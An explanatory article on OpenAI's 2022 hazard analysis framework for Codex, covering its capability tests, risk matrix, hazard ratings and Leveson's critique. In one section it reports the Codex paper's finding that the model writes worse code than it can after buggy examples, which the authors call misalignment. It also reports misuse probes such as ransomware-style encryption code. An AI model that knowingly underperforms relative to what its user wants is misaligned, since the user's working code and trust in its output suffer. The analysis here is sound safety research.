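# OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis framework for code-generating language models

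## The paper and the engineering practice behind it

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for judging the risks of releasing Codex, OpenAI's language model for writing computer code. All five authors worked on the paper while at OpenAI. The method adapts hazard analysis, which engineers of aircraft, weapons and power plants use to search a design for ways it could cause harm. Khlaaf and colleagues kept the technique's general form but wrote new definitions of harm, and they began with tests of what Codex could do.

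### Codex and its release

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT models on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the research version, whose training data came from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Filtering left 159 gigabytes of Python. A user typed a comment, a function name or the opening lines of a program, and Codex continued from there. The prompt therefore served as the specification, the statement of what the program should do.

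Programmers could use Codex through GitHub Copilot, a code-editor assistant that suggested lines or whole functions as they typed. Companies could also use it through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which let their own software send prompts to the model and use the replies. The production models behind these services descended from the research models in the 2021 paper but were not identical to them. OpenAI deprecated the Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a separate family of coding agents.

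When announcing the API, OpenAI (2021) said that GPT-3, its earlier text model, could affect the world only through the mind of a reader, while Codex produced code that a computer could run. This difference explains much of the safety concern. A false sentence does no damage until someone believes it, but a faulty line of code can go into a program and run thousands of times without anyone looking at it again.

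The research model's first attempt was wrong on most of the short test problems that Chen and colleagues set. When they prompted Codex to set up encryption with standard libraries, it frequently chose clearly insecure settings. They worried most about code that looks correct but does something else, which novices would struggle to catch. They also judged that Codex did not make malware materially easier to write, though they expected stronger models to change that.

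### Hazards, risks and the search for them

In engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a moving car not slowing enough when the driver presses the brake pedal. The cause could be a brake-fluid leak, worn pads, or a floor mat jammed under the pedal. The effect might be a dented bumper or the death of a pedestrian.

Assessing the risk of a hazard means judging how bad the harm would be and how probable it is. A total loss of braking on a motorway can kill but happens rarely, while a slightly longer stopping distance in the rain happens on every wet day and usually does no harm. Both are hazards, and an engineer with a limited budget must rank them before choosing controls such as a second hydraulic circuit or a warning light. Hazard analysis is the organised search for hazards, their triggers and their effects, which provides the information needed for that ranking.

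The formal definitions behind Khlaaf and colleagues' framework come from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E. The department defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability.

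The standard divides the analysis into tasks, and the Codex paper borrows from several of them:

- In a *preliminary hazard analysis*, engineers list the hazards of a proposed design, make a first estimate of each one's risk and suggest ways to reduce it. They work from the best data they have, including accident records from similar and older systems.
- In a *subsystem hazard analysis*, they look inside each part of the system for failures, timing errors and design defects. They treat the human operator as one of the components.
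- In a *system hazard analysis*, they put the parts back together and look for hazards in the connections between them, including several things going wrong at once.

Engineers might first analyze the car's brakes while they are still only a design. Later, they would analyze the hydraulics and the anti-lock electronics separately, then check whether the two could interact to release the brakes at the wrong moment even if both worked exactly as designed.

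Khlaaf and colleagues describe their approach as "reminiscent of a preliminary System Hazard Analysis" that goes on to sort and prioritise hazards within each "subsystem". The quotation marks around "subsystem" are theirs, and they are warranted because the paper uses the term loosely. Its subsystems are hazard sources, broad areas in which to look for trouble, such as applications, regulatory oversight, or alignment (how far the model's behaviour accords with what its user intends). Unlike a brake line, which an engineer can remove and inspect, "applications" covers everything that customers might one day build. The borrowed structure helps a team look for hazards across a wide field without missing an area, but it does not divide Codex into components as a subsystem analysis divides a car.

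### A military standard and one of its critics

Khlaaf and colleagues cite two sources for the idea of risk factors, the things an analyst looks for because they could lead to harm. The sources are MIL-STD-882E and a 2019 report by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Chen and colleagues had cited Leveson's report a year earlier.

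Under the standard, a team identifies hazards, assesses their risks, chooses measures to reduce those risks and checks that the measures work. An official with the proper authority has to accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard. The Department of Defense rates each risk by looking up its severity category and probability level in a table called the risk matrix. The Codex framework has the same kind of table.

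Leveson criticizes that table in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, a journal article from the same year as the report. Leveson grants that defining severity causes some trouble but considers likelihood the larger problem, because nobody can predict it accurately. Engineers usually build a new system because the old ones no longer meet their needs, so records of the old ones are a weak guide. The way people use the new system then changes over time.

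Software does not wear out like a brake pad, and a duplicate copy gives no protection against a design mistake because it contains the same mistake. Leveson traces almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements, which often left something out.

The article's main example is the Black Hawk, a US Army helicopter. The official risk assessment rated several losses of information and communication as relatively unlikely. Leveson's team applied its own method, systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), and found realistic ways each of these events could happen, some of which involved no broken part. In a second case, a naval vessel entered service based on its official assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, in a scenario that seems to match one the STPA team had identified.

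This is thin evidence for judging risk matrices in general, and Leveson calls it anecdotal. It comes from a few projects where the critics were trying out their own alternative. Still, the article reports no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, so the standard practice is no better supported.

Leveson recommends using the matrix to rate hazards instead of individual component failures. The analysis starts from the losses that people most want to avoid and works back to the hazards that could produce them. The Codex framework partly follows this order, since it ties its severity levels to four defined kinds of loss. But Khlaaf and colleagues also kept the probability scale, the part of the matrix Leveson trusts least, so they needed some basis for their probability estimates. The capability tests were meant to provide it.

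The two sources also differ on intentional harm. The Department of Defense counts only unintentional harm as a mishap, with an exception for planned environmental damage. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson includes both inadvertent and intentional causes, and defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. This broader definition is more useful for a code-writing model, because an analysis limited to accidents would miss cases where a criminal asks for malicious code and the model provides it without malfunctioning.

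### The authors

Khlaaf brought the engineering background. The biography in Khlaaf (2022), a summary of the paper written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes a specialist in safety-critical software for systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. Khlaaf had led audits against IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft. The biography also lists formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The paper reflects that training by judging Codex partly on properties that verification specialists use to describe programs.

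Khlaaf and Mishkin were the primary authors. The other three were Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage, and all five also appear on the 2021 Codex paper. Brundage, Krueger and Khlaaf had earlier worked together on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report with many authors on mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims about AI. Khlaaf and colleagues cite it when noting that the languages Codex mainly wrote, such as Python and JavaScript, do not lend themselves to formal verification, which meant an auditor could not simply demand a proof that the generated code was safe.

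### Two papers and two releases

GitHub and OpenAI had been building Copilot together for about a year before the public saw it. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) quoted GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, as saying that hundreds of developers were already using it internally every day. GitHub opened a limited technical preview on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021).

The Codex paper followed in July. In its section "Broader Impacts and Hazard Analysis", Chen and colleagues report key findings under headings that range from over-reliance to legal implications. They wanted to encourage a norm of detailed impact analysis in major machine-learning projects. In an appendix, they outline how they tested the model against harder and more abstract specifications, and promise further discussion and results in "a forthcoming paper". OpenAI opened the API as a private beta on 10 August 2021.

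Khlaaf and colleagues published the promised paper on the framework a year later, on 25 July 2022, so outsiders could read the full method only after Codex had been in use for more than a year. By 24 May 2022, 70 applications were running on Codex through the API, according to OpenAI (2022).

Publication dates don't show what OpenAI knew internally or when. Khlaaf and colleagues write that they performed a hazard analysis for the Codex API and used their test results to estimate hazard probabilities, but they don't say whether they finished before the API opened. The clearest statement about influence comes from Chen and colleagues, who write that work towards responsible deployment of the production models informed some of their findings. They add that they based their analysis on the research models unless they said otherwise, and that it was not a full account of any product's safety features.

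Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the analysis affected the release. For models offered as a service, the July 2021 paper suggests user review, restrictions on use, monitoring and rate limits. A month later OpenAI opened the API to selected applicants, promising to review applications and scale them up gradually. These precautions resemble the paper's suggestions, but OpenAI described them as a continuation of the safety groundwork it had laid with GPT-3, and it could have adopted them without any hazard analysis of Codex. The published record shows that OpenAI carried out an analysis and released the model with the kind of precautions the analysis recommended, but not that the analysis delayed the release or changed its terms.

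### When nobody knows how the system fails

Traditional hazard analysis relies heavily on knowledge of past failures. A mechanic, for example, can list the ways brakes fail because people have seen brakes fail for more than a century. System-safety slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list "Failure modes must already be known" among the limits of one technique that catalogues failures, and recommend it for standard parts with few, familiar failure modes.

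A preliminary analysis under the military standard draws on mishap data from similar and older systems, but Codex had no such history, and in 2021 there were hardly any older systems to consult. The Department of Defense accepts verbal descriptions of probability where nobody has measured a rate, so the analysis could have proceeded without numbers. The harder problem was identifying the possible failures, since a team cannot assign even a rough probability to one it has not thought of. Leveson, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, notes that people tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily think of a plausible cause. Few causes come to mind for an unfamiliar technology, so unaided guesses will probably understate the risk.

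Part of this difficulty predates language models. Leveson (2024) argues in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that traditional analysis no longer provides the information needed to prevent losses in complex systems that depend on software. Developers of a flight-control program at least have a written specification of what it should do, but OpenAI had none for Codex because users supplied a new one with each prompt.

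Khlaaf and colleagues note that risk assessors normally rely on assumptions about a system's capacities, limitations and failure modes, which nobody yet fully understood for language models. The team therefore tested what Codex could do before rating its hazards, an order they concede "may seem counter-intuitive".

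## Measuring what the model can do before rating its hazards

How probable a hazard is depends partly on what the model can do. If a model cannot write more than one working function at a time, nobody can use it to build the software for a missile. Other hazards arise when the model fails, such as when a novice pastes in a function that looks right but is wrong. Existing tests of code generators did little to help the team assess either kind of hazard. Khlaaf and colleagues write that those tests mostly posed simple problems confined to one function or module and did not cover safety.

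### Grading the request instead of the code

Researchers had suggested judging code generators by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the linearly independent paths through a program. Code with no branches has one path, and each if-statement adds another. More paths create more chances for mistakes, so the count roughly indicates how many bugs the code may contain. Khlaaf and colleagues object that it does not measure skill. The count varies with the task and the programmer's experience. For example, a beginner may need a dozen branches for a task that an expert can do with two.

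They make a similar objection to algorithmic complexity, the rate at which a program's running time grows with the size of its input. Checking a list of names one by one takes time proportional to its length. Repeatedly halving an alphabetical list is far quicker when the list is long, but the slower method is sensible for ten names. Nobody can judge an algorithm without knowing the problem it is for, and its speed has no direct relation to human ability.

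Both measures describe the code the model produces. Code is only right or wrong relative to a specification, so the team decided to grade how demanding the specification was, much as an employer decides how difficult a job to give a new programmer.

People write prompts in ordinary language, which is expressive but vague. Specialists in formal verification have languages that are both expressive and precise, such as temporal logic, which can describe a program at any level from its overall purpose down to the code. Few working programmers can use these languages, and requiring them would defeat the purpose of a model that accepts plain English. Khlaaf and colleagues instead took the properties that make a formal specification demanding and applied them to English prompts. For the tests, they assumed a user who knew how to state requirements, because they wanted to find the upper limit of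 Codex's ability. The hazard analysis also considered inexperienced users.

### The attributes and the results

The first attribute is the level of abstraction, meaning how far the request is from the code. "Build a booking system for a clinic" is a high-level request, while "Write a function that returns the number of days between two dates" is a low-level one. For the clinic request, the model has to work out the smaller requirements and decide how to divide up the program. Khlaaf and colleagues found that Codex did best when a single function or module could solve the problem. It did poorly when a solution had to span several modules and the prompt left the architecture open, and it could not handle the requirements for an aircraft. Within one module, success depended more on how much relevant code the training data contained than on how abstract or terse the prompt was.

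Interdependent variables are quantities that a program must track together. For example, an invoice total depends on price, quantity, discount and tax, and the discount may itself depend on the quantity. Codex gave encouraging results with two or three related variables. With four or more, it had trouble connecting them to the intended output, especially when the prompt was unusual, even though the specifications were short and fairly concrete. The paper also predicts continuing trouble "beyond three or more variables", so the boundary between three and four is not exact.

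Temporal reasoning concerns a program's past and future states. A safety property rules out a bad state, such as division by zero. A liveness property requires progress, such as a loop eventually ending. Codex handled both fairly well in short, narrow tasks, but on more complex and unusual ones it produced wrong code or none, except when the prompt was a common exercise. This exception makes the result hard to interpret, because a correct answer to a familiar exercise may come from the training data and reveal little about reasoning.

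Codex did worst on concurrency. If two customers try to book the last seat on a flight at the same moment, the program needs atomicity, so that each booking happens completely or not at all, and synchronization, so that one process waits for the other when it must. Concurrent programs may also need fairness, which means that a process that keeps becoming ready to run eventually gets its turn. Codex produced no correct solutions to problems that required any of these, however detailed the prompt. This may be partly because programmers more often write concurrent systems and cryptography in languages such as C and C++, which were not the main ones Codex had learned.

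A nondeterministic program can give different outputs for the same input, as a simulated die does. Codex easily wrote random number generators. It also wrote much of the routine code for machine-learning programs, such as code to load MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Some of this code was wrong, but users could easily fix it, and the authors thought it might help people build new models faster.

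The last attribute covers information-flow properties, which belong to a class called hyperproperties. One of them, noninterference, means that secret inputs do not affect what an ordinary user sees. In a payroll system, for example, a clerk's screen should look the same whatever the director earns. Checking this means comparing runs that have different secrets, because a single run cannot show a leak. Khlaaf and colleagues report no test result for this attribute. They found it hard even to devise a suitable prompt, and they inferred from Codex's other weaknesses that it could not write the building blocks of such programs.

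These findings are hard to assess because the paper contains no prompts, counts or scores for the attributes. A reader cannot tell whether Codex was tested on closer to five concurrency prompts or five hundred, and failing all five would be much weaker evidence than failing all five hundred. The paper acknowledges that a human expert had to put significant effort into interpreting and classifying the outputs, but it does not report whether a second expert would have classified them the same way. It also reports that one word in the prompt often decided whether the code was correct, and that existing comments and variable names had a large effect, so the choice of prompts could have changed the verdict on an attribute.

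The published accounts also differ on how well Codex handles high-level specifications. In the appendix that first described the method, Chen and colleagues write that Codex had shown "preliminary capabilities to consistently solve for high-level specifications". The main text of the same 2021 paper says that Codex struggles with longer and higher-level ones. The 2022 paper drops the favourable sentence and emphasises the limits. The team may have run more tests or reconsidered, but neither paper explains the change. The change matters because the probability rating for misuse in safety-critical systems relied on Codex being confined to narrow tasks.

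### The experiments in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues published experiments that were easier for other people to check. Several used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that the team wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many public ones. The problems had an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved about 70% of them at least once.

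To estimate such figures, the team generated *n* = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number *c* that passed. The chance that a random selection of *k* programs includes at least one that works is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The score is the average over all problems. If 10 of the 200 programs pass, the chance is 5% for one attempt and above 99.9% for 100. Which figure matters depends on the hazard. A novice may accept the first suggestion, whereas a patient attacker who can test the results may keep asking until something works.

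Another experiment measured how sharply Codex's pass rate fell as instructions grew longer. The team wrote 13 building blocks, each consisting of a single instruction for changing a piece of text and a line of code that carried it out. The instructions included "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string". The team then joined the blocks into longer and longer prompts, and each added block cut the pass rate by a factor of about two to three. By contrast, a human programmer who can carry out two such steps in order can carry out ten, given time.

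Chen and colleagues published an example of a related weakness. They asked Codex for a function that would add 3 to *y*, subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, and return the product of *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. Codex changed *y* and *x* but not *w*, and returned only *z* times *w*. This fits the later finding about four or more variables, though it is only one case, chosen as an illustration.

### When the prompt already contains bugs

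Chen and colleagues used the buggy-prompt test to find out whether Codex would write worse code than it was capable of when the user's own code was bad. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early or a one-character typing error. Before each new problem, they placed three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. They also ran the problems with no examples for comparison. In some runs, they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

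The test used 158 problems, and the paper does not explain why this is fewer than HumanEval's 164. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Larger models were better programmers overall, but the gap grew with model size, which counts against expecting larger models to fix the problem.

Chen and colleagues call this misalignment. They define a model as misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it could have produced the preferred output and could tell which one the user wanted. The runs with correct examples support the claim that Codex could write better code. To support the claim that it could tell what the user wanted, they assumed, without testing it, that a little extra training would teach the model to detect the instruction. They also considered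 whether the buggy examples had affected the model simply by being unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub is full of poor code. The behaviour is well supported, and the team released the test data, but calling it misalignment depends on the untested assumption about training.

### Insecure code and biased code

For the security test, Chen and colleagues used five prompts asking for encryption code and generated about 30,000 samples from models of different sizes. They looked for two choices that cryptographers agree are mistakes: RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, which are too easy to break, and the AES cipher in ECB mode, which leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Models of every size made these mistakes in "a significant fraction of cases", with no robust trend across a roughly tenfold range of sizes. The test probably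 undercounted insecure code, since samples that passed could still have been unsafe in other ways.

The team also tried to misuse Codex. It was poor at writing the malicious inputs that attackers use to break into databases, but it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, a component of ransomware. It was worse than basic scanning tools at finding security flaws. Attackers publish malicious packages under misspellings of popular package names to catch people who mistype them. If a user began to type one of these misspelled names, Codex would complete it.

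To test Codex for bias, Chen and colleagues gave it the opening line of a function for classifying people and let it write the rest. When the function was named "gender", Codex often wrote code that allowed exactly two genders. When it was named "race", many completions used a few mutually exclusive categories, and several used only "white", "black" or "none". In a few cases, Codex continued from a function for classifying age to suggest classifying emotion. The team also compared the comments that Codex and GPT-3 wrote about particular groups. Both models used "terrorist" and "violent" more often near "Islam" than near the names of other religions.

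These probes show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often a typical user would encounter it. The authors point out that the prompts were leading, that counting nearby words misses context, and that they tested research models without the filters a product might have.

### Coding ability in 2026

All of these results describe models from 2021, and coding ability has changed a great deal since then. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks it with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% horizon as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published new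 results on abilities that could help speed up AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. On the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

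Like the 2022 method, METR's time horizon grades the task and compares the model with people. But it times human experts, which produces a number, and it replaces most of the expert judgement with automatic checks. Its tasks are also no longer confined to one function. A typical multi-hour task resembles debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. The time horizon does not sort tasks by attributes such as concurrency or linked variables, so it cannot show when each of Codex's weaknesses disappeared. It also does not measure how often the finished code contains security flaws of the kind that Chen and colleagues found.

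The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Ordinary work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

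Models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, roughly the job Khlaaf's team had done by hand, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it at this task within a year.

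## Rating hazards and choosing controls

Khlaaf and colleagues gave each hazard a row in a table and published three simplified rows as samples. One covers Codex's tendency, seen in the buggy-prompt test, to write worse code when the code in its prompt contains mistakes.

This hazard arises when a programmer using Copilot to improve a codebase enters a prompt with a bug in it, perhaps without noticing, and Copilot adds further defects. The resulting codebase is unsafe and endangers the security and privacy of whoever uses the finished software. The team filed the hazard under alignment because the programmer wants working code, but Codex continues the mistakes.

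The team rated this hazard 2B on the hazard risk index, meaning that the harm would be critical (2) and the event probable (B). The row lists the controls: static analysis (inspecting a program without running it) and security tools, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these in place, the rating falls to 2C, meaning the harm would be equally severe but only occasional. To verify the controls, the team proposed red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and human evaluation of the model's alignment.

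The search for hazards covered six sources:

- applications, from health care and political microtargeting to safety-critical systems
- alignment
- system design and implementation, including the user interface, documentation and the origin of the data
- regulatory and legal oversight, including intellectual property, export control and privacy
- defense and security
- economic and environmental impacts

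### Losses and severity

To rate severity, the team first had to decide what counted as harm. Khlaaf and colleagues thought the standard definitions too narrow for language models, so they defined four losses that could apply to any such model:

- **L1, direct harm.** The model's output causes or contributes to a risk of physical, emotional or psychological injury, or of damage to property or the environment. This loss also covers denial of important services, infringement of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures.
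- **L2, incitement, manipulation or radicalization.** The output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others, or it drives people towards extremism.
- **L3, discriminatory harm.** The output contributes to systemic harm against a group, as when a loan-screening tool quietly turns down people from certain neighbourhoods.
- **L4, consequential error.** The output leads people or institutions into misjudgements that make someone's life worse. Bad medical information can count, but a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not.

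The severity categories refer back to these losses.

| Category | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death; permanent total disability; direct harm; loss of the system; significant environmental damage that cannot be reversed |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; significant but reversible environmental damage |
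| 3, major | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people; moderate, reversible environmental damage |
| 4, minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

The first row is a problem because direct harm includes emotional injury. Suppose Codex writes an insulting comment into someone's program and the person is upset for an afternoon. No sensible team would rate this catastrophic, but the definitions allow it because the harm is direct. They also allow a rating of minor, because the injury has no long-term effect.

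The second row has a different problem. Read literally, it counts discrimination as critical only if it may put at least three people in hospital, and unfair loan decisions rarely do that. The hospital clause, like much of the row's wording, comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), and Khlaaf and colleagues added their new harms in front of it. The team nevertheless rated biased code 2 (critical), perhaps by treating it as an error affecting many people.

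Khlaaf and colleagues also dropped the standard's dollar thresholds, which run from under $100,000 for negligible losses to $10 million or more for catastrophic ones. Property damage now appears in the table only under direct harm, so a broken phone and a burned-down factory fall in the same category.

### Probability

The five probability levels are frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). The Department of Defense defines each level for both a single item and a whole fleet. A probable mishap, for example, will happen several times in the life of one item and frequently across the fleet.

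When rating brake failures, the item is a car. Khlaaf and colleagues do not specify the item for Codex. It could be one suggestion, one programmer, one application or the whole service, and the choice can change the letter used to rate a hazard's probability. If one suggestion in a thousand has a fault, someone who asks for ten suggestions is unlikely to encounter it, but a service that handles a million requests a day would produce it about a thousand times.

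The team used a numerical guide to probability based on the military standard but did not publish the figures. The standard's previous edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), gives examples in which a probable mishap has a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 over an item's life, and an occasional one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the Codex team's guide was similar, lowering a rating from B (probable) to C (occasional) implies that the controls make the harm roughly ten times less likely.

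### Twenty codes and four decisions

Four severity categories and five probability levels give 20 codes. Khlaaf and colleagues assign each code to one of four decisions.

| Decision | Hazard risk index |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and rectify immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
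| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The 2012 standard also has four bands: high, serious, medium and low. They match the bands in the Codex table for 17 of the 20 codes. The other three codes (3A, 2D and 3C) are one band lower in the standard, so the Codex table is slightly stricter.

The Codex bands probably come from an older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C System Safety Program Requirements* (1993). An appendix to that edition gives two example matrices. The first groups all 20 codes exactly as the Codex table does and labels the top two bands "unacceptable" and "undesirable". The second groups them as the 2000 and 2012 editions later did. The 1993 edition also uses the term "hazard risk index", whereas the 2012 edition uses "risk assessment code". Khlaaf and colleagues list "system loss" as catastrophic, a term that appears in the 1993 severity table but not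 the 2012 one.

Khlaaf and colleagues cite only the 2012 edition, so they may have taken the older bands from a textbook or a template from an earlier job. The order to stop operations is not in the 1993 matrix, where the top band is unacceptable and "might require immediate corrective action". The editions agree on the codes of all the sample hazards, so the choice of edition did not affect the published decisions.

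The buggy-prompt hazard has an initial rating of 2B in the table, which means that OpenAI should stop operations. The controls lower the rating to 2C, which is still undesirable and requires a decision from upper management. The paper does not record who made that decision for Codex or what they decided.

The 2012 standard requires a representative of the system's users to formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Under the Codex table, management decides, though many of the people at risk would be using software that someone else wrote with Codex.

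### Biased code and weapons software

The biased-code row also goes from 2B to 2C. This hazard arises when a programmer uses Codex to write code that classifies people by gender, race, nationality, social class or another sensitive characteristic. Codex might suggest code that allows only two genders, and the finished application would then misgender some users. The team thought the harm could be greater if programmers took such suggestions as standard practice.

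The controls are usage policies, blocked completions, documentation and more careful selection of training data. Red teaming and continuous evaluation would verify them. As with the buggy prompts, the risk is unacceptable before the controls are applied, and upper management still has to accept or reject the risk that remains afterward.

In a note beside the rating, the team calls the distribution of harm a critical consideration. A form with two gender options, for example, works for most people but fails the same minority every time. But the index has only a digit and a letter, so this hazard gets the same code as one that affects everybody equally. The Department of Defense's 1993 standard partly addressed this problem by asking engineers to separate hazards with the same index by their "risk impact", which included social, economic and political effects. Khlaaf and colleagues borrowed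 the older bands but did not include this step.

In the remaining and most alarming sample, a hostile state or political group gives Codex a high-level specification for an aerospace or weapons system, Codex successfully writes part of it, and the system kills or injures people. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. The Department of Defense generally takes improbable to mean less than one in a million. The capability tests were good evidence that Codex could not write a missile's software in 2021, but they could not establish odds that small. The rating also depends on the model staying weak, so the team called for continuous evaluation. Language models can now code far better than the one the team tested.

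The two proposed controls were limits on how many requests a user could make and on how many nested or helper functions Codex would generate. These lowered the rating from 1E to 3E, which is a drop in severity. That is strange, because a rate limit makes a weapon slower to build but no less deadly. One would expect the probability to fall instead, but E is already the lowest level on the scale. The 2012 standard has a sixth level, F, for eliminated hazards, but a rate limit would not justify using it. Perhaps the team meant that Codex would contribute less to the finished weapon. Managers may accept either rating after review, so the change does not affect the decision.

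All three new ratings are more precise than the evidence behind them. Khlaaf and colleagues write that it "is still an open question" how far each control lowers the index. The military standard distinguishes the initial risk from the target risk, which is the level a manager plans to reach. If the new ratings are targets, they make sense as goals for later tests. But the column heading is "Effect of Control on HRI", so a reader could easily mistake them for measured results.

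### Leveson's objections to the matrix

Khlaaf and colleagues cite Leveson's white paper on the risk matrix but do not answer its criticism. According to the summary in *Nancy's White Papers*, the paper describes the matrix's problems and ways to get better results from it. The related journal article details the objections. Leveson doubts that anyone can predict likelihood, and also argues that the matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order even when the estimates are right.

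Under the example figures in the 2000 military standard, a risk matrix can rank a hazard with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. Suppose one hazard would cost $2 million and has a probability of 1 in 100,000, for an expected loss of $20. Another would cost $150,000 and has a probability of 1 in 200, for an expected loss of $750. The matrix rates the first as serious and the second as only medium because its categories are so wide. "Remote" alone covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand. An organization may have good reason to give a catastrophe more weight than its expected cost suggests, but it should do so deliberately.

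Such errors are most likely when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Leveson cites work by the risk analyst Anthony Cox showing that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than chance. Eight to Late (2009), a blog explaining Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common. The three Codex samples fit it, since the deadliest is by far the least likely. Leveson adds that potentially catastrophic events tend to get too little attention when their estimated frequency is low.

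Severity is also hard to rate when the outcome could vary widely. A bug in generated code might be caught by a test within a minute or expose a million medical records. Rating the worst case makes nearly every bug critical, while rating the expected case may be too optimistic. Khlaaf and colleagues do not specify which they used. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* mentions the same difficulty. It recommends using a matrix to pick out issues that need a closer look, but warns against using one as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

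Another objection is that rating each hazard in its own row can miss accidents that hazards cause together. In Leveson's helicopter example, a crew might cope with losing either its altitude reading or its radio, but an accident becomes much more likely if it loses both in fog. With Codex, a vague prompt, an insecure suggestion and a tired reviewer might each be harmless alone but cause an accident in combination.

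The Department of Defense also doubts that the matrix suits software. In its 2012 standard, it warns that nobody can base the probability of a software failure on historical data. Engineers must instead judge how bad the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hardware, and these judgements determine how thoroughly they analyze and test the program. The Codex team used the ordinary matrix. The software method would not have suited a model that suggests code for people to use in any way they like. Leveson also rejects that method, because careful programming does not fix a wrong requirement.

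Leveson proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls. A cause scores best if engineers can eliminate it through design, second best if they can make it rarer through design, and third if they can only detect it and deal with it when it occurs. It scores worst if they can address it only with training and procedures. Leveson concedes that this method still takes engineering judgement and that it assumes stronger controls make accidents less likely.

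This would have suited the Codex team, which already had a list of controls for each hazard and very little data on frequency. Khlaaf and colleagues say they used the index to compare risks and to see which hazards were worth controlling. Their rough ratings are defensible for that purpose but are a weak basis for deciding whether to stop operations.

### The other hazards

Khlaaf and colleagues left out their full list of hazards for lack of space. They describe the most pressing ones but don't give their ratings. Several involve people trusting Codex too much. A novice may accept code that looks right but isn't. An experienced programmer may stop checking and miss a safety problem that manual work would have revealed. Khlaaf and colleagues call this "falling asleep at the wheel". Poor documentation or a misleading interface makes both mistakes more likely.

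Other hazards come from what people might build with Codex. It could suggest vulnerable code for applications, including safety-critical ones. It could also speed up neural network development, making disinformation, deepfakes and surveillance cheaper. A user might get around the coding features and use Codex as a general text generator, with the biases that such models learn from the internet.

Codex might reproduce code whose licence restricts its use, and it was unclear whether the developer, the customer or the end user would be liable. US export rules could also apply to foreign-made products if controlled American content made up at least 25% of them.

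The economic hazards in the framework include job losses among programmers, a concentration of wealth and power among those with access to the tools, and uneven effects within the profession. Front-end developers, who build the parts of software that users see, tend to be a more diverse group than other programmers, so automating their work first could make the field less diverse. The framework also lists the models' energy use as a hazard.

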